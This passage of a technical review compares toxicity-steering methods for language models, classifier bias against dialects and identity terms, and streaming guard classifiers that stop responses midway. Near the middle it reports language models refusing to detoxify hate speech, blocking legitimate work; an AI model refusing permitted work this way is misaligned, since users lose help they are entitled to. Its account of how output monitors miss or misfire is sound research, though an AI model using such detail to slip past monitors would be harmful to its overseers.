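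RAD performs best in both comparisons on GPT2-Large. SASA can reduce toxicity further on that model, to 0.083 on ordinary prompts, but with a perplexity of 12.12. RAD's toxicity was still falling at the highest strength Ko and colleagues tried, so a stronger setting might have matched SASA's toxicity.

On Llama-2-7b with challenging prompts, SASA produces less toxic text than RAD at the same perplexity only at the strongest settings. Interpolating between the published points gives both methods an average maximum toxicity of about 0.53 at a perplexity of about 7.0. With gentler steering, RAD's output is much less toxic. At a perplexity of 5.92, its average maximum toxicity is 0.684, compared with an interpolated value of about 0.79 for SASA.

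SASA achieved its best result on RealToxicityPrompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model further trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. On challenging prompts, SASA reduced the model's average maximum toxicity from 0.727 without steering to 0.234, and its toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171. SASA's best figures for Llama-2-7b, which has had no such training, were 0.426 and 0.447.

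Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model's hidden states more informative about toxicity. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would be a better test.

The mismatch between RAD's tokenizer and Llama's may also explain the pattern. A developer steering a model from another family could train a new reward model with that family's tokenizer, but these results don't show how SASA would compare with RAD retrained this way.

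Ko and colleagues also tested Self-Debiasing, which needs no labeled data. It describes toxic text in a prompt, checks which words become more likely and suppresses them. On challenging prompts with GPT2-Large, its average maximum toxicity was 0.380 at a perplexity of 14.27. Interpolation puts SASA at about the same toxicity at that perplexity. SASA does better only with stronger steering. It reached 0.267 at 15.40, which Ko and colleagues count as a clear win, while Self-Debiasing reached 0.286 at 21.56. RAD does better than both in the range it covers, with a toxicity of 0.383 at a perplexity of 10.26.

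### A rerun at low temperature

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, by Saglam and Kalogerias, reran the earlier methods and rescored all their outputs because Perspective had changed. The experiments used 1,199 challenging prompts, a temperature of 0.1, and three continuations per prompt instead of 25. The table shows results for GPT2-Large. DeStein shifts the model's activations away from toxic text, and TIDE is the paper's own method.

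| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

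SASA had almost no effect here. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that a low temperature concentrates nearly all the probability on one token, and SASA's adjustments are too small to change that. At a temperature of 0.1, a token that leads by 1 in the raw logits leads by 10 after scaling, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely as its rival. RAD could still work if the program adds the steering term after scaling, because it can then shift the gap by up to β. SASA's scores have to add up to 1, so with 20 candidates, one of them toxic and the rest equally harmless, a β of 100 shifts the gap by only about 5.

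A β of 500 would shift it by about 26 in the same example, and Ko and colleagues used values that high. The SASA results in the table stop at a β of 100, so they show that SASA needs a different setting at low temperature but don't rule out that it can work there. Many chatbots and coding tools run at low temperatures, so anyone who adopts SASA for one would have to tune β again.

TIDE changes the embeddings of the prompt and leaves the decoding as it is. With Φ(X) as the toxicity score of the completion for prompt embeddings X, its estimate of the gradient is

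g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Here each Uᵢ is random noise of the same shape as X, μ is a small scale factor and N is the number of trials, which is 8 for GPT2-Large. If a random change makes the completion more toxic, the estimate points in that direction. TIDE moves the embeddings the opposite way by a fixed distance and stops as soon as the completion scores below 0.5. The changes are small enough that the nearest token to each embedding is still the original one, so the prompt reads the same.

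TIDE had a lower perplexity than RAD with a β of 75 (5.53 compared with 6.25) at about the same toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias report that TIDE also had the best trade-off between toxicity and fluency in most of their tests on Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B. However, it takes up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

TIDE also has an advantage that the other methods lack, because it searches using scores from Perspective, the same classifier used to evaluate the results. Its toxicity probability of 0.003 mostly shows that the search ended before its ten-round limit. On GPT2-Large, the search took 3.17 rounds on average and scored nine completions per round, so TIDE used about 29 Perspective scores per text. A filter that drew up to 29 drafts at a normal temperature and kept the first one to pass would be a fairer comparison than RAD, which never uses Perspective scores.

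### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Yidou-Weng and colleagues' method, LTLA, calculates the average toxicity of all possible endings exactly, but for a simpler model that approximates the language model. It needs neither a gradient nor a classifier on embeddings.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. It moves at random among a fixed number of latent states, typically 4,096, and each state has its own probabilities for the next token. LTLA predicts the current latent state s from the language model's hidden state and then computes

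P(non-toxic ending | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(non-toxic ending | s)

Suppose the model has only two latent states, a calm one that leads to a non-toxic ending 98% of the time and a hostile one that does so 50% of the time. If the calm state has a probability of 0.7 given the text so far, the chance of a non-toxic ending is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.50 ≈ 0.84. The last factor in the formula doesn't depend on the prompt, so the program can calculate it once and reuse it, which keeps the extra decoding time to 14%.

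The calculation only works with a very simple toxicity classifier, one that ignores context and just multiplies together a fixed weight for each token. LTLA adds the ability to steer away from a sentence that is likely to end in an insult before the insult appears.

On GPT2-Large, LTLA lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152 and toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015, while perplexity rose from 25.57 to 29.81. (The paper's summary labels the second pair average toxicity, but its full table labels it toxicity probability.) On texts of about 1,000 tokens, toxicity probability fell from 0.226 to 0.006 and perplexity didn't rise.

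MuCoLa's perplexity is almost the same, at 29.92, and its average maximum toxicity is twice as high in Yidou-Weng and colleagues' table, but the table uses older Perspective scores for MuCoLa. DExperts is a better comparison because its continuations also have newer scores, from a period when unsteered GPT2-Large had nearly the same toxicity probability (0.257). These newer scores give DExperts an average maximum toxicity of 0.201 and a toxicity probability of 0.021. LTLA is still ahead on both measures and on perplexity, but its lead in toxicity is much smaller than in the table, where DExperts has 0.314 and 0.128.

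Nearly all of the gain comes from looking ahead with a hidden Markov model. Connecting that model to the language model's hidden states adds very little, since TRACE, an earlier version without the connection, reached 0.163 and 0.016 at the same perplexity. LTLA also takes work to set up. Yidou-Weng and colleagues generated 10 million texts with GPT2-Large to train the hidden Markov model, and another language model would need its own.

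### When the classifier and the judge learned the same lessons

Perspective and most of the steering classifiers share Jigsaw's standard for labeling toxicity. If they also miss the same toxic text that this standard misses, Perspective's scores overstate how much toxicity steering removes.

Suppose readers would call 30 out of 1,000 continuations toxic, and the classifier and the judge both flag the same 21 of them. If steering removes those 21, the judge's count falls from 21 to zero, while the readers' count falls from 30 to 9. If the judge still missed 30% of toxic texts, but independently of the classifier, it would flag about 6 of the remaining 9. Its count would then fall from 21 to about 6, which matches the 70% reduction that readers see. The judge's error rate is the same in both cases, so the distortion comes from the overlap between its errors and the classifier's.

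In sentiment experiments, Kumar and colleagues showed that this overlap can change which method scores best. They trained DExperts once on movie reviews and once on Yelp reviews, then used three classifiers to measure how much of its output was positive.

| DExperts trained on | Judge trained on movie reviews | Judge trained on Yelp reviews | Judge trained on 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 91.2% | 83.4% | 95.4% |
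| Yelp reviews | 81.1% | 85.8% | 92.5% |

The movie version scores 10 percentage points better with the judge trained on movie reviews, but 2 points worse with the Yelp judge. The published toxicity comparisons in effect use only a judge trained on the same source as most of the methods.

A search also exploits its own classifier's mistakes. Pynadath and Zhang measured this on the sentiment task with a second classifier, trained on the same Yelp reviews but with its own embeddings. DAB's average score for positive sentiment was 0.99 from the classifier that steered it and 0.89 from the second one. BOLT's fell from 0.90 to 0.75. LM-Steer scored 0.90 on the second classifier, about the same as DAB, but its text was much less fluent.

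For toxicity, Perspective can serve as the second classifier and expose this kind of mistake, though not what Jigsaw's annotators missed. Comparisons among MuCoLa, DAB, BOLT, RAD, SASA and DExperts are less affected, since all six were trained on the Jigsaw comments and benefit in similar ways. Comparing them with other methods is riskier. LTLA's classifier is even closer to Perspective because it was trained on RealToxicityPrompts, whose toxicity labels are Perspective scores. Self-Debiasing uses no toxicity labels, so it doesn't have this advantage.

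### Choosing a new judge

The Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al., 2026) discusses. After that, nobody can score a new method the way earlier papers did. Teams that saved their continuations can rescore them all at once with a new scoring tool, which would also remove the differences caused by Perspective's updates, but published scores can't be converted if the continuations weren't saved.

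Detoxify, an open-source classifier, is the easiest replacement for Perspective. Anyone can download a fixed version, so its scores won't change over time. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored TIDE with Detoxify, and TIDE again had lower toxicity than the other methods at similar perplexity, so its advantage isn't only a result of Perspective's individual mistakes. But Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's comment datasets, so it probably shares many of the gaps in their labels.

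A language model with downloadable weights and fixed instructions, used as the judge, would be just as repeatable and less dependent on Jigsaw's labels. It would first need checking against human ratings, and its score of 0.5 wouldn't mean the same as 0.5 from Perspective. Fewer than one steered continuation in a hundred may be toxic, so people rating only a random sample would spend most of their time on non-toxic text. It would be more efficient for them to rate the texts on which two judges disagree, plus a smaller random sample to catch what both judges miss.

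## Do these filters suppress harmless text?

They do. In the earlier example, where 30 of 1,000 continuations were toxic and the classifier erred on 7% of each class, 68 of the 96 flagged texts, or about 71%, were harmless. In general,

harmless share of flagged texts = (1 − π) f / ((1 − π) f + π d)

where π is the share of all texts that are toxic, f is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and d is the share of toxic texts that it catches.

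The table shows how this share changes with the threshold, assuming the classifier's raw scores follow a bell curve of equal width in each class.

| Harmless texts flagged | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless share of flagged texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 970 (1%) | 22 of 30 | 31% |
| 29 of 970 (3%) | 26 of 30 | 53% |
| 68 of 970 (7%) | 28 of 30 | 71% |
| 258 of 970 (27%) | 30 of 30 | 90% |

The rate of toxic text matters just as much. If an abusive prompt makes half of all drafts toxic, only 7% of the drafts flagged at the 7% setting are harmless. If another method has already cut toxic drafts to 4 in 1,000, 95% of the flagged drafts are harmless.

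Real error rates also depend on the kind of text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, using collections that were half hateful and half harmless. The table gives the results for Perspective, and the last column converts them to a setting where 3% of texts are toxic.

| Test texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Harmless share of flagged texts |
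|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 57% |
| ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | 61% |
| SBIC (stereotypes and implicit hate) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 94% |
| HateXplain (short explicit posts) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 95% |

Some of the errors on HateXplain are probably posts that are rude without being hateful, which Perspective is right to flag.

Random false alarms do little damage, because the program replaces each rejected draft with another that is just as good. False alarms do more damage when they cluster on one subject. Suppose half of the drafts for a story mention that a character is gay, and the filter rejects 40% of those but only 5% of the others. The share that mention it would fall from 50% of all drafts to 39% of accepted drafts, without readers noticing that anything was missing.

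### Why harmless words count as evidence

False alarms are more common in text that contains certain harmless words, because these words appear unusually often in comments that people labeled toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) give two causes in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Many toxic comments attack minorities and so mention these groups by name. Crowd workers who don't know African American English may also label it toxic by mistake.

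The first effect can be strong. In the Jigsaw data, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so a mention multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 4.5. A classifier that treated the mention as independent evidence would raise a sentence's estimated probability of toxicity from 2% to 8%, enough to fail a 5% threshold. A good classifier also uses the rest of the sentence, but a short fragment may contain little else.

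*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were written in African American English. A later study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

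### Filtering a model with 1.4 billion parameters

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues examined what such classifiers do to a language model. Theirs had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from C4, a large collection of web pages. They compared three measures:

- removing training documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, the strictest of which left 22% of the documents
- filtering the output with their four-draft filter, whose classifier is based on BERT, a Google model
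- steering with PPLM

The measure of quality was the model's loss on existing text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. A model trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted web text about as well as a model less than a third its size trained without filtering. The loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic.

The loss also rose unevenly between groups. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414). Afterwards, it predicted the sentences about actresses less well than those about actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English started with a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English, the study's comparison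 dialect (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

All of these losses come from filtering the training data. They show that a classifier's bias can pass into a language model, but not that filtering the output does the same harm. Welbl and colleagues estimated that filtering the output by choosing the best of four drafts raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13, with little difference between groups.

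They warn against reading this as proof of fairness, because loss can hardly detect a biased filter. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token of a text with n tokens by no more than

(−ln ε) / n

A filter that let through only one in 10,000 texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.09. The model would almost never write about actresses, yet its loss would look nearly normal, because the formula counts the filter's penalty once per text and averages it over all the tokens.

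Human raters in Welbl and colleagues' study saw 300 continuations per setting. They agreed that the measures reduced toxicity and found the text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before. After strong measures, Perspective still scored some harmless continuations as toxic, including a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for music software called "Idiot B+" (0.81).

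The word "gay" was also more common in flagged texts. It appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from the unfiltered model, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so the word was a poor guide to toxicity.

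Perspective's scores also differed from the raters' judgments on dialect. Measured with Perspective, the strictly filtered model's toxicity probability was 0.22 when prompted with tweets in African American English and 0.14 with tweets in white-aligned English. The raters found little difference, though they saw only 100 texts per setting.

### Steering GPT-2 away from a dialect

Xu and colleagues applied three decoding methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten drafts. They also tested further training (DAPT). All four methods used the Jigsaw comments as training data.

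Their perplexity test measured how well the steered model predicted existing non-toxic tweets, whereas the usual test scores text the steered model wrote. A high perplexity therefore means that the steered model has become unlikely to write in that way. They used tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

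PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger steering widened such gaps. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong GeDi steering.

Crowd workers then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 100 prompts, half in African American English and half in white-aligned English. All the steering methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after the African American English prompts, especially in staying on topic. Raters judged GeDi's continuations more on topic half as often for these prompts as for the white-aligned ones.

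Part of the damage comes from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets. This mismatch can explain why perplexity rose on every kind of tweet, but it explains the gap between dialects less well, since the paired tweets had the same content.

### Bias at every token, or only near the threshold

The steering formulas suggest that some methods pass on more of a classifier's bias than others. What follows is inferred from those formulas, not measured.

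PPLM, GeDi, DExperts, FUDGE, RAD and SASA steer at every token, so even a small bias can carry over into the generated text. If a continuation about a gay couple has a toxicity score of 0.035 and one about a married couple has a score of 0.005, RAD with a β of 100 reduces the probability of the first relative to the second by a factor of about 20. A filter that blocks only continuations scoring above 0.05 would allow both.

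A threshold of 0.01, however, would ban the first continuation. MuCoLa and BOLT both use 0.01, so they allow harmless text only if its score is very low. CDD's thresholds of 0.25 to 0.75 allow text with much higher scores. DAB, which has no threshold, can favor one harmless subject over another every time.

### Do newer classifiers make the same mistakes?

The experiments by Welbl et al. and Xu et al. used models from 2021 or earlier. Newer studies mostly test classifiers on their own, not language models steered by them, and the results are mixed.

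Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often rely on group names to predict hate speech. In the most extreme case, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) gives a more favorable picture of large language models used as classifiers. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. When the researchers changed only the group and kept the rest of the wording fixed, the differences in false alarms shrank towards zero, but the differences in missed hate speech did not.

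It is also debatable whether flagging a reclaimed slur in generated text is a false alarm. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model belongs to no group, so it shouldn't use such words even where a person safely could. They accept that some applications are exceptions. Writing realistic dialogue for a novelist would be one.

Dialect still causes errors, but not always in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. One wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its error rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. A second filter caught less of the toxic content when prompts were in dialect.

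Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They started from web sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail, classified 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people as unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those about cisgender people. It did the same for 30.1% of the sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. The other two guardrails showed the same pattern.

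These gaps don't prove that the group names caused the verdicts, because the sentences also differed in content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences about Central Americans, for example, but a list of sexual terms matched 99.3% of them, so many probably came from pornographic pages.

Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. This is not an ordinary false-alarm rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators were deciding whether to remove the text from training data.

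### The same text in German

Language can matter even more than dialect. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than the same content in English. German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, compared with 0.012 for their English machine translations. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Across all thresholds, the median increase in removals was about 430%.

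Translation software might have softened the insults, so Nogara and colleagues also started from Italian tweets and translated them into German and English. The German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of the same articles.

The high scores for German seem to come from a technical fault rather than from identity terms. No particular words explained them, and the ten most common values made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. A higher threshold for German would reduce false alarms, but it couldn't restore the ranking of texts that received the same faulty score. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the model since.

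The language of a text can also affect how a filter scores a mention of identity. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports an older test of a text in which a man introduces "my story, as a gay man". Perspective scored the text's toxicity at 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. A threshold of 0.5 would have blocked only the German version.

### Actors and actresses

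Steering can also narrow a gap between groups. Ko and colleagues had Llama-2-7b continue 776 sentences about American actors and 776 about American actresses. The sentences came from BOLD, the collection Welbl and colleagues used to compare actors and actresses.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, actors | Average maximum toxicity, actresses | Toxicity probability, actors | Toxicity probability, actresses |
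|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.213 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without steering, prompts about actresses were twice as likely as prompts about actors to lead to a toxic continuation. With SASA, no prompts about either group did. This is a benefit because the toxic text that disappeared was more often aimed at women.

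Equal toxicity doesn't show equal quality, though. A program that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned an actress would also have a toxicity probability of zero. Ko and colleagues report no perplexity or human ratings by gender, so the continuations about actresses could have become vaguer or more repetitive than those about actors. Welbl and colleagues found such a gap on BOLD after filtering the training data. To rule it out for SASA, raters would have to compare steered and unsteered continuations for each group, as raters did for dialects in Xu and colleagues' study.

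### When harmless text needs toxic words

A news report may have to quote a threat, and a reply to a racist claim usually repeats part of it. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as opposed to using them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers can distinguish the two by pairing hateful statements with replies that experts had written to refute them.

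| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The margins of error are 4 to 10 percentage points, so the order of neighboring rows is uncertain. GPT-4 does better than Perspective's toxicity score on both measures. Models have improved greatly since, but *Same Sentence, Different Construct* still finds errors on counter-speech in 2026, and they are spread evenly across the groups it defends.

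Steering token by token makes the problem harder, because a quotation often comes before its rebuttal. One of the replies begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy" and then traces the idea to medieval stereotypes. Token-by-token steering is likely to avoid the word "greedy", whereas a filter on finished text can at least take the rebuttal into account.

This caution improves a method's score on the standard toxicity tests. The failures that Ko and colleagues list for SASA include a report of what a gang shouted at the police and an apology in which a man calls himself a vulgar name. Perspective scored both as toxic, although Ko and colleagues call the second debatable. A method that avoided quotation altogether would score better.

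Toxicity filters can flag medical text that contains no rude words. Stranisci and colleagues cite a sentence about scraping the skin of a wart to examine the blood clots inside. The Dolma project's filter, which uses a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, flagged it. Llama Guard 3 classified it as safe, and Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guardrail, rated it "controversial". An annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts would otherwise lose useful information.

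Filters can also flag harmless fiction that involves crime and violence. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Mahomed and colleagues generated 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them, and it flagged some genres more often than others.

Language models sometimes refuse even to remove the toxicity from hate speech. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on this task and found that they refused more often when the original text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. These refusals come from the models' safety training, not from a decoding filter, but they block the same kind of legitimate work.

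### What reduces the false alarms?

Better labels address the cause. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. But new labels are expensive, and Xu and colleagues noted in 2021 that training methods meant to ignore biased labels were still far from perfect.

Instructions help when the classifier is a language model. Gligorić and colleagues added an explanation of use and mention to the prompt, which significantly reduced the errors. In their error analysis, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of replies to hate speech and misinformation when it had correctly recognized a mention, compared with 15.8% when it had not. However, some of these replies may have been easier both to recognize as mentions and to judge harmless.

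Sometimes a poorly chosen threshold is the main reason a filter flags harmless text. On HateXplain, OpenAI's service flagged 41% of the harmless posts and missed only 9% of the hateful ones. Yet it ranked a random hateful post above a random harmless one 87% of the time, so a looser threshold could avoid many false alarms but would miss more hateful posts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on choosing a threshold. False-alarm rates at a single threshold can still differ widely between dialects, languages and groups, so developers should count false alarms separately for each.

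A second check would also help, and it would only have to cover the texts that the first classifier flags. In the opening example, those are 28 toxic and 68 harmless texts. If GPT-4 reviewed them with the error rates in the table above, and its errors were unrelated to the first classifier's, it would keep the flags on 22 of the toxic texts and 6 of the harmless ones. The harmless share of flagged texts would fall from 71% to about 21%, but six toxic texts that the first classifier caught would get through. In practice, the two classifiers' errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller. The approach suits filters on finished drafts, since a method that scores 20 candidates for every token would need far too many reviews.

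## How are hidden-state classifiers used to stop a response midway?

SASA uses a classifier on hidden states to change which words a language model chooses. Newer systems use similar classifiers only to monitor the text. The language model, here called the generator, writes its response as usual while the classifier scores the text after each token or sentence. If the score crosses a threshold, the program stops the response. Developers call such a classifier a streaming guard.

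*ADTGuard* (2026) gives an example of a response that uses friendly wording to ridicule. The risk score rose as the mocking suggestions accumulated and first passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236, so a reader would have seen only the first 104 tokens. On a harmless discussion of 424 tokens, the score never exceeded 0.0036, and the program released the whole response.

This method doesn't change the generator's wording, so perplexity doesn't measure its drawbacks. The main ones are delay and harmless answers cut short. Some unsafe text may also reach the screen before the response is stopped.

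### A broader idea of unsafe text

Most streaming guards are built to detect much more than toxicity. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists eight categories of unsafe responses, including instructions for violence, personal data and copyright violations. Insults and hate speech fall under "unethical acts", together with defamation and extremism. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) classes a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help, so its guard is no substitute for a toxicity classifier.

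Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harm depends on context. Users can treat such text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the English part of RTP-LX, a toxicity test of insults, slurs and similar prompts, the largest streaming version had an F1 of 92.6 in strict mode and 70.1 in loose mode. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 100.

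The results below combine all kinds of unsafe text, so they provide little evidence of how these guards would compare with the steering methods on toxicity.

### A second network beside the generator

Qwen3Guard's streaming version, released in 2025, is a Qwen3 language model with small classifiers attached to its last layer. It comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each time the generator produces a token, the guard uses it to update its own hidden states and labels the response so far.

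HaloGuard 2.0, from November 2026, has a simpler classifier. It puts a single linear layer on the final hidden state of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters:

pₜ = softmax(W hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state after t tokens of the response, a vector of 1,024 numbers. W has one row for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and the guard uses the probability of "unsafe". SASA's classifier is just as simple, but SASA leaves the underlying network unchanged. Lenin and colleagues trained the whole network, so its hidden states could adapt to the task.

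Both guards use their own hidden states, not the generator's, so they work with any generator, even one whose internals are inaccessible. But they have to process the whole conversation a second time.

Checking every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, the guard would interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token responses. Qwen3Guard flags a response only if two tokens in a row get a bad label. HaloGuard stops a response if two consecutive tokens each have a harm probability of at least 0.70, or if a single token reaches 0.975. The second condition lets it catch harmful answers that are only one token long.

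### Labeling unfinished text

Most training datasets have one label per response. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that copying the label "unsafe" to every token would teach the guard that words such as "I" and "The" are unsafe whenever they open an unsafe response. Labeling tokens one by one doesn't work well either. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that harm often comes from how words combine, so a token on its own may have no stable label.

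One solution is to mark where the unsafe content begins, and to label every token before that point safe and every later one unsafe. Zhao and colleagues find this point by having several language models continue the response from each token. The token fails the first check if the full-response version of Qwen3Guard judges at least 85% of these continuations unsafe or controversial. But language models sometimes add unsafe content to a harmless beginning, so a much larger model also judges the beginning without the continuations. The first token that fails both checks marks where the unsafe content begins.

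Lenin and colleagues found that onset labels aren't enough if the training data lacks variety. In their first training set, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were unsafe from the first token, so a guard could do well by classifying the prompt and ignoring the response. They tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard stopped only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe one, a mistake that a guard classifying the responses would sometimes make.

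To correct this, they generated 106,043 more responses in matched pairs. For about half of the unsafe responses, they generated a safe beginning and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful content began. They trained a copy of the guard on these responses and averaged its weights with the original's. False alarms on six benchmarks fell by 38%, and the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

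The benchmark gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the new data was designed partly around the guard's mistakes on those same benchmarks. Averaging also reduced the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the retrained copy detected 72.6% of onsets, compared with 47.6% for the averaged guard.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a response at the end of each sentence. It holds the sentence in a buffer until a guard has checked the response up to that point, while the generator writes the next sentence. The guard is a 4-billion-parameter language model that writes out its verdict, so it isn't a hidden-state classifier. Each check takes longer than it would with a linear layer, but an average response needs only 16 checks instead of 160.

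The classifier was trained on complete conversations and on partial ones that end at a sentence boundary, with extra examples from around the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, a set of labeled conversations, training on partial conversations raised the share of unsafe responses detected within two sentences from 61% to 89%. The classifier can still wrongly flag a sentence that quotes an insult if the criticism comes only in the next sentence.

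StreamGuard, by Kavumba and colleagues, predicts how the response will end. Its target is the average harm of the possible endings:

V(text so far) = average of harm(text so far + ending)

FUDGE's classifier learns a similar average, but from one actual ending per text. Kavumba and colleagues sample 16 endings for each training position, four from each of four language models, and average their Qwen3Guard scores, which makes the labels less noisy. If a quarter of all endings are harmful, a label based on one ending is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging over 16 independent endings reduces the standard deviation to 0.11.

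A guard that acts on a forecast can stop a response before anything unsafe appears, but it can also stop one that would have stayed harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would interrupt a text with a 60% chance of a harmful ending, although four in ten such texts would have ended harmlessly.

Using the highest of the guard's 16 scores instead of their average raised the share of unsafe responses stopped in time from 92.6% to 95.1%. But it also raised the false alarm rate from 4.5% to 6.8% on XSTest, whose harmless responses share much of their wording with unsafe requests.

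### Reusing the generator's own computation

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) attach the guard to the generator. Their method, ToRA, is meant for assistants that run on a user's device and write one response at a time. They tested it on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers.

The lower half of the network runs only once per token. A second path, called the verifier, then branches off from the generator's hidden state and passes through the upper 14 layers. It uses the generator's weights W plus a small learned correction:

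generator: y = W x

verifier: y′ = W x′ + s B(A x′)

A compresses the verifier's hidden state x′ to eight numbers, B expands them again, and s is a fixed scale. The corrections add only about 1% to the weights the graphics card has to load. A small classifier then turns the verifier's final hidden state into a probability that the response is unsafe.

The verifier also reuses the keys and values that the generator's attention layers have stored for earlier tokens. It computes its own key and value only for the current token and then discards them, so it never has to process the earlier text. The generator doesn't use the verifier's results, so the text is the same with or without the guard.

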